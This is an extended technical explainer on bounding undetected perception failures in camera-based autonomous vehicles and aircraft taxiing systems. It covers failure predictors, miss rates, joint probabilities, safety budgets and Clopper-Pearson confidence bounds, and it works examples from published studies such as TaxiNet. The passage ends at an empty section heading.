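# Bounding undetected perception failures in a closed-loop safety argument

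## What an undetected perception failure is

In many robots and vehicles, a neural network uses camera images to estimate where the machine is or what is around it, and a controller acts on that estimate. Because such networks make errors that engineers cannot fully foresee, designers often add a failure predictor, usually also learned, that raises an alarm when it classifies the network's output as unreliable. The alarm starts a fallback, such as braking to a stop. An undetected perception failure occurs when the estimate is wrong by more than the controller can tolerate and the predictor raises no alarm in time. A safety argument for the whole machine needs a limit on how often that happens.

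### An aircraft that taxis by camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) takes as its case study an experimental system that Boeing has been developing to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network, TaxiNet, uses each image from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the cross-track error (the distance in metres from the centre line) and the heading error (the angle in degrees to that line). The controller uses the two estimates to steer left, right or straight on. Engineers call this a closed loop because each estimate affects where the aircraft moves, and so what the camera photographs next. Safety here means staying within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

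The controller can tolerate a reading that is half a metre off, but a run of readings several metres off to the same side can steer the aircraft onto the grass. A perception failure is any error larger than the error tolerance, which is the largest perception error under which engineers have shown the controller to be safe. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, define a "perception fault" in the same way and point out that the designer has some choice in setting the tolerance. A wide tolerance makes the controller drive more cautiously at all times, while a narrow one triggers the fallback more often. In the TaxiNet study, Păsăreanu and colleagues counted an output as misbehaviour if it was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The network's average errors were about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees, so failures would not be rare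 under a tolerance that tight.

The size of the error determines whether an output is a perception failure, whether or not the image looks unusual. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that finds the runway in landing images. With medium fog added, the network erred on 26% of the images. A monitor designed to detect unusual images rejected about four in five of the images the network had handled correctly.

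### The failure predictor and the fallback

Sinha and colleagues simulated a taxiing aircraft whose network was trained only on images of clear mornings. In each of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates degraded at once, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

Their remedy starts from an anomaly score, a single number that rises as the estimate becomes less trustworthy. When the score crosses a threshold, the aircraft switches to a fallback that uses only measurements from outside the vision system, because a fallback that used the suspect estimate would be subject to the same failure. The fallback also has to be safe from wherever the aircraft is. A drone that lands on command, for example, may come down on a road. Their controller therefore keeps a safe fallback available throughout normal operation.

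TaxiNet's simpler predictor tests a condition on the values of neurons inside the network. If an image fails the test, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of failed tests in a row.

An alarm that comes too late to prevent a crash counts as no alarm. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, applied this rule to a simulated car with an emergency brake. They allowed the monitor to brake only in the last 2 seconds before a crash, a window they chose based on the car's top speed, reaction time and braking distance. If the monitor detected the obstacle but the car still hit it, they recorded a crash.

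### Four outcomes

The unit for counting is the demand, which may be a camera frame, an encounter with an obstacle or a whole run. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) describes four possible outcomes for each demand on any component with a checker attached. The counts below are invented and describe a test on 1,000 taxiway images, each from a separate run and each counted as one demand.

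| | Predictor silent | Predictor alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception within tolerance | 893 | 57 (false alarms) | 950 |
| Perception failure | 10 (undetected failures) | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 903 | 97 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The error rate is the share of all demands on which perception fails: 50/1,000, or 5%.
- The miss rate is the share of perception failures on which the predictor is silent: 10/50, or 20%.
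- The false alarm rate is the share of correct estimates that set off an alarm: 57/950, or 6%.
- The joint probability is the share of all demands on which perception fails and the predictor is silent: 10/1,000, or 1%.

A safety argument ultimately depends on the joint probability. It is easy to confuse with the miss rate because papers report their counts over different totals. On ordinary test images, the runway network of Dario and colleagues erred 20.2% of the time. With three monitors running together, 10.5% of all images were still misread and accepted, which is the joint probability. The miss rate is the share of errors that the monitors accepted, 10.5/20.2 or 52%. The monitors also rejected 39% of the images that the network had read correctly.

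A low joint probability means little without the false alarm rate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that a monitor that warns on every input makes the network safe but its performance bad.

### The joint probability as a product

The rates in the table obey a simple rule:

P(failure and silent) = P(failure) × P(silent given failure)

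With the invented counts, the rule gives 50/1,000 × 10/50 = 10/1,000. The proof is just the cancellation of the 50s. The rule is the definition of conditional probability, so it holds however strongly perception failures and the predictor's silence depend on each other. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) gives the same relation, rearranged, in which the "residual hazard" (here the joint probability) divided by the share of wrong predictions equals the miss rate.

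The cancellation works only if both fractions contain the same 50 failures, so both factors must refer to the same perception network and predictor under the same operating conditions.

Suppose engineers retrain TaxiNet and fix 30 of the 40 failures the predictor used to catch. The error rate drops from 5% to 2%. The 10 undetected failures remain, so the miss rate is now 10/20, or 50%, and the joint probability is still 1%. Anyone who multiplied the new error rate by the old miss rate of 20% would get 0.4%. Terrosi and colleagues discuss this shortcut for self-driving cars, where it appeals because measuring two moderate rates takes far less testing than measuring one tiny one. They call the saving "illusory". Popov and Strigini go further and argue that a checker's detection rate cannot even be defined without a specified component to monitor, or at least a specified population of such components.

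Operating conditions matter in the same way. Here are the same 1,000 demands, split by weather:

| Weather | Demands | Failures | Undetected failures | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 800 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Wet | 200 | 30 | 9 | 30% |

At an airport where 40% of demands are wet instead of 20%, the same system would fail on 7.5% of demands and miss 25% of those failures, so the joint probability would be 1.9%. Applying the old miss rate of 20% to the new failure rate would give 1.5%.

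### Three claims that go by the name of independence

In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of systems built from several different programs, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) complain about the "profligate" use of the word "independent" in their field and note that only statistical independence has a formal definition. Calling a perception network and its failure predictor "independent" can mean at least three things.

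**The alarm is unrelated to the error.** If failure and silence are statistically independent, the predictor is useless. In the invented test, the predictor alarms on 9.7% of all demands. If those alarms were random, it would catch about 5 of the 50 failures, and the joint probability of failure and silence would be 4.5% instead of 1%. Real monitors can come close to this. In the ordinary runway test of Dario and colleagues, a check on the aircraft's position and attitude rejected 23% of the images that the network got wrong and 20% of those it got right. A check on brightness and similar image properties rejected 20% and 19%. Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would have caught nearly as many errors. A monitor of the network's internal values did better, rejecting 20% of the images the network got wrong and 8% of those it got right.

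**The miss rate is the same for every kind of failure.** In the weather table it is not, and an engineer who overlooks this can go wrong while using only correct measurements. Weighting the two miss rates by how common the weather is gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. Multiplied by the 5% error rate, that makes 0.5%, half the true figure. The mistake lies in the weights. A miss rate is a share of failures, and 30 of the 50 failures happen in the wet, so the right average is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. Popov and Strigini derive the general formula, which in the terms used here is

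P(failure and silent) = (average error rate) × (average miss rate) + covariance,

where both averages run over demands. The covariance measures whether the demands on which perception fails most are also those on which the predictor misses most. Here it is positive and adds the missing 0.5%. With a predictor that did its best work in the rain it would be negative. Since nobody knows its sign in advance, leaving it out yields neither an upper nor a lower bound.

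**Unrelated faults do not make the two components' failures statistically independent.** The components may well have unrelated faults if separate teams built them with separate training data and perhaps separate sensors. But low sun on a wet taxiway can still spoil both the estimate and the alarm. Popov and Strigini cite both experiments and theory against the expectation, which many engineers find reasonable, that separately developed programs will fail independently. Separate development is a reason to hope for a low miss rate, but the rate still has to be measured.

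The product rule needs none of these claims.

### Why a high detection score does not settle safety

Researchers usually summarise a failure predictor's performance by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of failures caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen correct estimate, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, lists it among the standard measures.

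Suppose that 45 of the 50 failures score higher than every correct estimate and the other 5 score lower than every correct estimate. The AUROC is 0.9, but no threshold catches those 5 without an alarm on every image, so in practice the miss rate cannot fall below 10%. If we add 950 easy images, such as images of a dry taxiway at noon, and they all score even lower, the AUROC rises to 0.95 but the predictor misses the same 5 failures. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) warns of this kind of inflation in image classification. It also warns against comparing scores across different classifiers, because each produces its own set of failures to detect.

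A deployed machine uses one threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all of them. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based car detection, considers what happens when engineers reuse a threshold under different conditions. More wrong detections may then go unflagged because errors have become more common or because all the scores have shifted together, and either can happen without changing the AUROC.

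Frame-by-frame scores also leave out what the machine does next. Guerin and colleagues attached a monitor to a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. The monitor missed about a quarter of the detector's errors on individual frames and raised false alarms on 6.5% of frames. It prevented only half of the accidents, and it cut the car's driving time by 80% because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a more informative test, which runs the same scenarios with and without the monitor. In one such experiment, the monitor prevented every runway exit that the network would have caused, though that result covers only the scenarios in the test set.

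### What a confidence bound is

The 1% in the invented test is an estimate from a sample. A second test of 1,000 images might show 6 undetected failures, or 15. A confidence bound allows for this chance variation. For 10 undetected failures in 1,000 demands, the upper 95% bound is about 1.7%. If the true joint probability were that high, only about one test in twenty would show 10 or fewer. The 95% means that, over many tests, bounds computed this way fall below the true value at most 5% of the time.

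A test with no undetected failures still leaves an upper bound on the failure rate that is above zero. Littlewood and colleagues give the standard example. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, one needs about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. A system that failed on average once per 1,000 demands would get through that many with a probability of 0.999 to the power 4,600, or about 1%. For 1 in 10,000, one needs 46,000 demands.

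The arithmetic is valid only if the test demands are independent draws from the conditions of use. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption for TaxiNet, and a second one, that those conditions do not change over time. A bound calculated from a thousand images taken on dry mornings would be valid only for dry mornings.

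## Writing the miss rate into the safety argument

Whether a 5% miss rate is acceptable depends on how often perception fails, how well the fallback works and what else the proof of safety assumes. A safety argument combines these in one inequality that bounds the probability of harm. Engineers have to decide exactly which events to count before putting numbers into it.

### Choosing what to count

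Every count depends on the error tolerance, so the tolerance has to be chosen first. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) expresses it as a perception contract, which gives the set of readings that perception may return for each true state of the vehicle. The contract must meet two conditions. Conformance means that the actual readings always fall inside the set. Correctness means that the controller keeps the vehicle safe whichever reading in the set it receives. Engineers can prove correctness from equations for the vehicle and the controller, but they can usually check a neural network's conformance only on data.

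Widening the set makes it easier for the network's errors to stay within it, but the controller must then tolerate larger errors. If TaxiNet may be off by 3 metres, a reading of 4 metres could mean that the aircraft is 7 metres from the centre line, 1 metre short of the limit. The controller then has to slow down or correct hard at readings that are usually harmless. With a tolerance of half a metre, by contrast, a good failure predictor would keep stopping the aircraft for harmless errors.

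The demand should be a unit in which harm either happens or does not. For the aircraft, that is one run along the taxiway. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) studies a car that must brake for stationary objects, and counts each approach to an object as one demand. The expected number of collisions on a route is then the probability of a collision per approach times the expected number of objects. The same probability can be reused for a road with more objects of the same kind, although adding up repeated demands brings its own complications.

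Their car example also shows how to set the deadline for an alarm. The car starts to brake when the estimated distance to an object falls below a threshold. The buffer is that threshold minus the car's known stopping distance. At 10 metres per second, with 10 camera frames per second and a buffer of 20 metres, the car has 20 frames in which to detect the object and still stop in time. A failure predictor has the same window, minus the time the fallback takes to start. If it averages its scores over 10 frames before raising an alarm, it uses half of those 20 frames.

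Engineers must also decide which errors matter to the vehicle's plan. Missing a parked car behind the vehicle rarely matters, but missing one ahead may be fatal. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that makes this distinction. It starts from a fault that another component has already detected, such as a car that the radar registers but the camera misses. The monitor constructs an alternative scene that includes the missed car, predicts how both scenes might develop, and estimates the probability that the alternative is dangerous when the perceived scene is not. It raises an alarm only if that probability is high.

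The team designed 100 simulated driving scenarios with artificial faults, 24 of which ended in a collision. The monitor flagged 22 of the 24, on average 4.7 seconds before impact, and raised false alarms in 5 of the other 76. A more cautious method, which allows for every road user steering towards a collision, flagged 23. Its reported accuracy implies that it also raised false alarms in 71 of the 76 scenarios without a collision.

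The experiment assumed the fault had already been detected and made the alternative scene by adding noise to the true one, so the 22 out of 24 result does not give the miss rate of a complete system. If a fault detector caught 90% of these dangerous faults, and the success rate on those stayed the same, the two together would catch about 83%. Counting only dangerous errors changes both the error rate and the miss rate, so engineers have to measure both again.

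### From an undetected failure to harm

Suppose engineers have proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway as long as perception stays within the tolerance and certain other assumptions hold. Now take a run that ends in harm even though those other assumptions held. If the predictor raised an alarm in time, the fallback took over and must have failed. If there was no timely alarm, the controller stayed in charge, and by the proof it can only have caused harm if perception exceeded the tolerance. That is an undetected failure. Every harmful run therefore involves at least one of three events, which gives

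P(harm) ≤ P(undetected failure) + P(fallback fails after an alarm) + P(another assumption of the proof fails).

The sum is a valid bound whether or not the events are independent, because the probability that at least one occurs never exceeds the total of their probabilities. The bound is too high if some runs contain two of the events, since those runs count twice, or if some undetected failures do no damage. Sinha and colleagues prove an end-to-end theorem for their taxiing aircraft that depends on how they set the alarm threshold.

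The three probabilities call for different evidence:

- **Undetected failure.** This is the error rate times the miss rate, both per run. Estimating it takes runs under the intended operating conditions, with a trustworthy record of where the aircraft really was.
- **Fallback fails after an alarm.** This is the probability of an alarm, true or false, times the share of alarms after which the fallback fails. Tests have to start the fallback where alarms really occur. By then, bad estimates may have taken the aircraft several metres off the line, and if most alarms come in the rain, braking tests on a dry taxiway will give too low a figure.
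- **Another assumption fails.** The proof may assume that the aircraft responds to steering as its model predicts, that the run starts near the centre line and that the sensors used by the fallback work. Each assumption needs its own evidence.

### A budget for one run

Suppose the target is at most 1 harmful run in 10,000, and perception fails in 1 run in 100. Without a predictor, undetected failures alone could exceed the target a hundredfold. If engineers allot half the target to undetected failures, the miss rate must satisfy

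0.01 × miss rate ≤ 0.00005, so miss rate ≤ 0.5%.

The predictor may miss at most 1 failure in 200. Dario and colleagues' three runway monitors missed about half of failures, although that figure is per image.

Suppose also that the predictor raises an alarm in 2% of runs and that the fallback fails after 1 alarm in 1,000. The budget then looks like this:

| Event | Calculation | Runs per 100,000 |
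|---|---|---|
| Undetected failure | 0.01 × 0.005 | 5 |
| Fallback fails after an alarm | 0.02 × 0.001 | 2 |
| Another assumption fails | what remains | 3 |
| Target | | 10 |

About half the alarms in this example are false, and they add risk as well as delay because each one relies on a fallback that might fail. If alarms occurred in 5% of runs, the fallback would fail in 5 runs per 100,000, leaving none of the allowed failure rate for the other assumptions.

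The same figures help decide how sensitive to make the predictor. Per 100,000 runs, cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.5% removes 5 undetected failures, and each extra percentage point of runs with an alarm adds 1 fallback failure. On safety grounds alone, the cut is worthwhile if it adds alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

### Subtracting the failures that the predictor catches

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, reach a similar bound by starting with all failures and subtracting the detected ones. Their example is a network that recognises stop signs on German roads. The harmful event is that the network misses a sign and gives no warning, and the target is a probability of at most 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. Their formula is

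P(unsafe) ≤ p(1 − s) + s − p × d.

Here p is the probability that the network misses a sign under the conditions it was designed for, s is the probability of meeting other conditions, such as a redesigned sign or a road in France, and d is the share of misses that the runtime check detects. The formula counts every case outside the intended conditions as unsafe, because nobody can test a representative sample of them. When s is zero, the formula reduces to p(1 − d), the network's error rate times the runtime check's miss rate.

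The subtraction is slightly too large. Misses under the intended conditions make up p(1 − s) of all cases, so detected misses make up p(1 − s)d, not p × d. The correct bound is p(1 − s)(1 − d) + s. In the example the difference is about 3 in 10 million, which is too small to matter, but it would grow if the vehicle often left its intended conditions.

A cautious argument needs an upper bound on p and a lower bound on d, since overestimating detection makes the system look safer than it is. Kläs and colleagues describe d as a lower bound but print the inequality the wrong way round, though the value they use is right. They suppose that the check detects 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, and enter 0.30 for d, roughly the lower bound at 99.99% confidence.

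With s at 0.0005, the formula then allows an upper bound on p of 0.0021, compared with 0.0015 without the runtime check. The looser limit is useful, but the network in the example would still not meet it, because 200 misses in 100,000 images give an upper bound on p of about 0.0026 at the same confidence.

Combining the two bounds also lowers the confidence. Each bound has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 2 in 10,000. The result therefore has 99.98% confidence, not the 99.99% that Kläs and colleagues attach to it. The loss is larger at ordinary confidence levels, where two 95% bounds together guarantee only 90%. To claim 95% for the combination, engineers can compute each bound at 97.5%. The value of s may also be wrong, since it usually rests partly on expert judgement.

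Wrong labels can hide failures too. To allow for 1 wrong label in 1,000, Kläs and colleagues add 0.001 to the measured failure rate, which lowers the limit on the measured rate from 0.0021 to 0.0011. The 0.0011 limit assumes that the runtime check catches 30% of the hidden failures, although nobody has measured its catch rate on them. If it catches none of them, the limit falls to about 0.0007.

### Working back from a collision to missed frames

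A limit per run or per encounter still has to become a requirement on a network that processes one frame at a time. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) derive such requirements by working backwards from a dangerous behaviour of the vehicle. Their MoSAFE method finds which sequences of planner inputs could produce that behaviour, then which tracker inputs could produce those sequences, until it reaches the output of the neural network.

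They illustrate it with a car that travels at 15 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. Normally the car brakes gently for 15 seconds and stops 5 metres short. Whenever perception loses the vehicle ahead, the car stops braking and may speed up again. Once perception recovers, the car can brake up to eight times as hard as planned, so it can make up for short interruptions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate how much total interruption could lead to a collision in the worst case:

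| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed |
|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s |

At 10 frames per second, fewer than 19 missed detections in the 150 frames cannot cause a collision, whatever their timing. This limit is cautious because it assumes the worst timing. In one of the paper's examples, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, but a single badly timed interruption of 2.39 seconds would do the same. The limit also sets a deadline for a failure predictor. In this model, an alarm that starts full braking before the 19th missed frame is early enough to prevent a collision, but the model leaves out reaction delays and errors in measured distance and speed.

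The remaining step is to estimate how often a network misses that many frames. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) estimate this for a laser-based detector in a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 kilometres per hour. In their system, a collision requires at least 14 missed frames out of at most 55, partly because the tracker keeps a vehicle in memory until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row.

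The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames of ordinary scenes and in 4.5% of 67 frames of crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error raised these figures to 6.7% and 11%. Treating frames as independent, Salay and colleagues calculated the chance of 14 or more misses as about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 for crowded ones. Weighted by how common the scenes are, this comes to about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, although the detector did slightly better in them, because with only 67 frames the margin for sampling error more than doubles their miss rate. The easiest improvement would be to test more crowded scenes.

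The assumption that frames are independent is a more serious weakness. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. Suppose the detector never recognises the shape of 1 stopped car in 1,000. The chance of 14 missed frames is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times their result, even though the average miss rate per frame has hardly changed.

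### Monitoring the other assumptions

A valid safety proof may not apply if its assumptions fail during operation. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring those assumptions while the system runs. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof assumes that the vehicle starts in a verified state and moves as modelled, that its errors in locating the pipeline and measuring the distance to obstacles stay within limits, and that the obstacle detector neither misses obstacles nor reports ones that aren't there. Murky water or a current that pushes the vehicle off course can violate these assumptions.

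Not all of these assumptions matter at once. When the detector reports no obstacle, it may have missed one, but the accuracy of its distance measurements is irrelevant. When it reports an obstacle, that accuracy matters, and so does the possibility that the obstacle does not exist. (The formula printed in the paper swaps missed and falsely reported obstacles, contradicting the explanation beside it.) Leaving out the irrelevant assumptions gives a tighter bound without reducing safety.

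The follow-up paper, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), attaches a monitor to each assumption. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds at that moment. If a monitor is calibrated, its assumption holds in 90% of the cases where it outputs 0.9. When a proof needs two assumptions to hold together, one way to combine their monitors is to multiply the outputs.

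Multiplying the monitors' outputs requires the assumptions to be independent, and calibration errors carry over into the product. Suppose the product is x, the monitors are off by at most e₁ and e₂, and x is larger than both errors. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that, under certain independence conditions, both assumptions then hold with probability at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). For a product of 0.9 and errors of 0.05, the guaranteed probability is only about 0.72.

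They call it cautious to treat the two assumptions as independent, unless a common cause can make both fail. That warning applies to a vehicle that needs at least one of two sensors to work, since a common cause can disable both. When a proof needs both assumptions, a common cause makes their failures overlap, so multiplying their separate probabilities of holding underestimates the probability that both hold, which is the safe direction.

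For an argument written in advance, adding the failure probabilities is simpler and barely loosens the bound. If each of two assumptions fails 5% of the time, both hold at least 90% of the time, however they depend on each other. Assuming independence would raise that figure only to 90.25%.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the monitors on a model car that has to climb a hill and on the underwater vehicle. For the car, the product of their outputs predicted safety with an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.70 and 0.67 for the separate monitors. But in the worst band of outputs, it overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points for both vehicles. A monitor with errors that large can justify starting a fallback, but it cannot show that an assumption fails in fewer than 3 runs per 100,000.

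### A proof whose condition failed

Miao and colleagues tested their perception contracts on a simulated car that uses a camera to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They ran 54 scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With learned perception, only the nine scenarios in clear weather ended safely, and the other 45 ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. The controllers did not cause these failures, because all 54 scenarios ended safely with perfect perception.

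Miao and colleagues then corrected the readings instead of raising an alarm. A second network takes each reading and infers a set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of them. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe as long as the set always contains the true state. The correction recovered 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios, and the recovered runs took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. In the logs of the remaining 12, the true state had fallen outside the set.

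Those 12 scenarios do not contradict the theorem, because its condition did not hold in them. Miao and colleagues had trained the second network on data from three hours of simulated driving, and in new scenarios its set contained the true state for 91.2% of the test samples. How much the theorem guarantees depends on how the other 8.8% are distributed, which cannot be determined from the overall percentage. If they are spread evenly, almost every run will contain some of them, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a whole run. If they cluster in heavy fog, the theorem may still support a useful bound in clear weather.

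The car had no failure predictor, so nothing triggered a fallback when the inferred set left out the true state. Adding a predictor could help, but engineers would have to measure its miss rate on exactly the readings where this happens.

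## Counting undetected failures in test data

The budget for one run allowed 5 undetected failures per 100,000 runs. To check a system against such a budget, engineers run the perception network and the predictor together on data for which they know the true state. They count the undetected failures and compute a confidence bound from the count. Most mistakes come from the choice of data and the labels.

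### The procedure

1. **Fix the definitions.** Write down the error tolerance, the demand, the last moment at which an alarm still helps, the alarm threshold and the versions of both components.
2. **Hold out data.** Set aside runs that played no part in training the network or the predictor, or in choosing the threshold. Their mix of weather, light and places should match the operating conditions.
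3. **Label every demand.** Record the true state for all of them, including those on which the predictor was silent.
4. **Count the joint event.** Run both components on each demand and count the undetected failures.
5. **Compute the bound** from that count and the total number of demands.

The second step applies to the predictor as well as the network, because a predictor trained on a failure will probably recognise it again. It also applies to choosing between candidates. Suppose ten versions of a predictor are unfit for use, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes can be as high as 50%, so engineers who pick the best of the ten need fresh data to test it. Guerin and colleagues assume in their experiments that the test sets represent the conditions of use, and they warn that this assumption would need strong justification in practice.

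It is easy to divide by the wrong total in the fourth step. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) distinguishes two measures for a classifier that can reject an image. Selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Generalized risk is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, which is the joint probability. Papers commonly report selective risk, and multiplying it by the share of accepted outputs gives the joint probability.

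### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Suppose a test of n independent demands contains k undetected failures. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that solves

P(k or fewer undetected failures in n demands, if the joint probability is p) = 0.05.

The left side adds up the binomial probabilities n!/(i!(n − i)!) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k, and statistical software finds p. After a test with no undetected failures, only the first term remains:

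(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean test of 3,000 demands gives a bound of 1 in 1,000. When failures are rare, the bounds for other counts are also simple multiples of 1/n:

| Undetected failures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper 95% bound | 3.0/n | 4.7/n | 6.3/n | 7.8/n | 10.5/n | 17.0/n |

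A test with one undetected failure needs 58% more demands than a clean one to support the same bound.

Simpler formulas can give bounds that hold less than 95% of the time. The textbook estimate plus 1.645 standard errors gives an absurd bound of zero after a clean test. The Wilson interval, a popular improvement, gives about 2.7/n. If the true rate is 2.8/n, a test comes out clean 6.1% of the time, and each time the Wilson bound is too low. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses Clopper-Pearson because its error rate never exceeds the stated one. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) also use it to bound perception errors in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*.

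Software often prints a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in a simulated car. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, and they report an upper limit of 3.6% on the false-alarm rate, which is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. The one-sided 95% bound is 3.0%.

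They computed no such limit for the misses, which matter more for safety. In 100 difficult scenarios, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of those failures (93.5%). With only 31 failures, the upper 95% bound on the miss rate is 19%. The scenarios deliberately included heavy rain, glare and fog, so the 31% failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary driving.

Engineers also have to fix the size of the test in advance, as Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. Suppose a team needs a bound of 1 in 1,000 and plans 3,000 demands. If one undetected failure occurs, the team extends the test to 4,744 demands, where one failure in total is still acceptable. A system with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of the intended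 5%, and each further extension would raise that probability.

Berk and colleagues themselves use a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior distribution, a statement of how likely each error rate is before the test. With their prior, a clean test gives a limit of about 1.9/n. This is about a third lower than the classical limit, entirely because of the prior. If the true rate were 2/n, 13.5% of tests would come out clean and give a limit that is too low, so 1.9/n is not a confidence bound in the sense used here. Berk and colleagues note that another common prior gives the same limit as the classical calculation.

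### The counts for TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues published enough counts to do the calculation for TaxiNet. They sorted the aircraft's true and estimated headings into three classes (left, straight and right) and tabulated them for 11,108 test images. A second table covers the 9,125 images that passed the guard, which is their name for the test on neuron values that serves as the predictor. Here each image counts as a demand, and each misread heading class counts as a failure. The counts below are sums of entries in the two tables, and the rates are ratios of those counts. The paper does not state these miss rates or joint probabilities.

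| True heading | Images | Misread | Misread and passed | Miss rate | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 91 | 89 | 97.8% | 4.2% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 2,287 | 1,513 | 66.2% | 21.5% |
| Right | 1,972 | 955 | 588 | 61.6% | 29.8% |
| All | 11,108 | 3,333 | 2,190 | 65.7% | 19.7% |

The network misread 30% of the headings, and the guard let about two-thirds of those errors through. If the images were independent, the 95% bounds would be 20.3% for the joint probability and 67.1% for the miss rate. The guard is still better than chance. Of the 1,983 images it rejected, 1,143 had a misread heading, compared with about 595 expected if it had rejected the same number at random.

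The overall miss rate does not show how much the guard's performance varies with the true heading. The guard caught 367 errors and rejected only 9 correct readings when the true heading was to the right, but caught 2 errors and rejected 108 correct readings when it was to the left. Left headings still have the lowest joint probability of an error and a miss, because the network seldom misreads them.

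The overall 19.7% depends on how often each heading occurs in the test set, and a different controller would change that mix. Scarbro and Mangal, whose cases include TaxiNet, therefore bound the probability of each reading separately for each true state. They divide the permitted error among the bounds so that all of them hold together, which for three headings means allowing each bound a third of the 5%. The highest of the three bounds on the joint probability is then about 32%, for headings to the right. The overall joint probability cannot exceed that figure for any mix of headings, provided the images are independent and images of each heading keep looking as they did in the test.

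These numbers are not a fair score for the guard, because they count misclassified headings. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived the guard's rules from a separate set of 5,554 images to catch estimates off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. A heading estimate can fall in the right class despite being 6 degrees off, or in the wrong class when it is only 1 degree off. Some of the 840 rejected images with a correctly classified heading may have had a distance error of more than 1 metre, in which case the guard was right to reject them. A fair test would count the errors over 1 metre or 5 degrees among the images that passed.

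What happens after an alarm also affects which rate to use. If each alarm stopped the aircraft, the rate would be 19.7%, the share of all images with an undetected heading error. But TaxiNet's system takes another picture after an alarm, so nearly every request for a reading ends with an image that passed. Of the 9,125 images that passed, 2,190 (24.0%) had a misread heading. If each new picture is independent of the last, 24.0% is the chance that the controller receives a wrong heading. This is the selective risk, which equals the joint probability when each demand is a request for a reading instead of an image.

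It is worth checking that published counts add up. The heading counts do, but the counts for distance from the centre line after the guard do not. The printed row totals sum to 9,094 and the individual entries to 9,184, while 9,125 images passed the guard. A miss rate for distance would therefore be based on a table with at least one error.

### Counting directly or multiplying two rates

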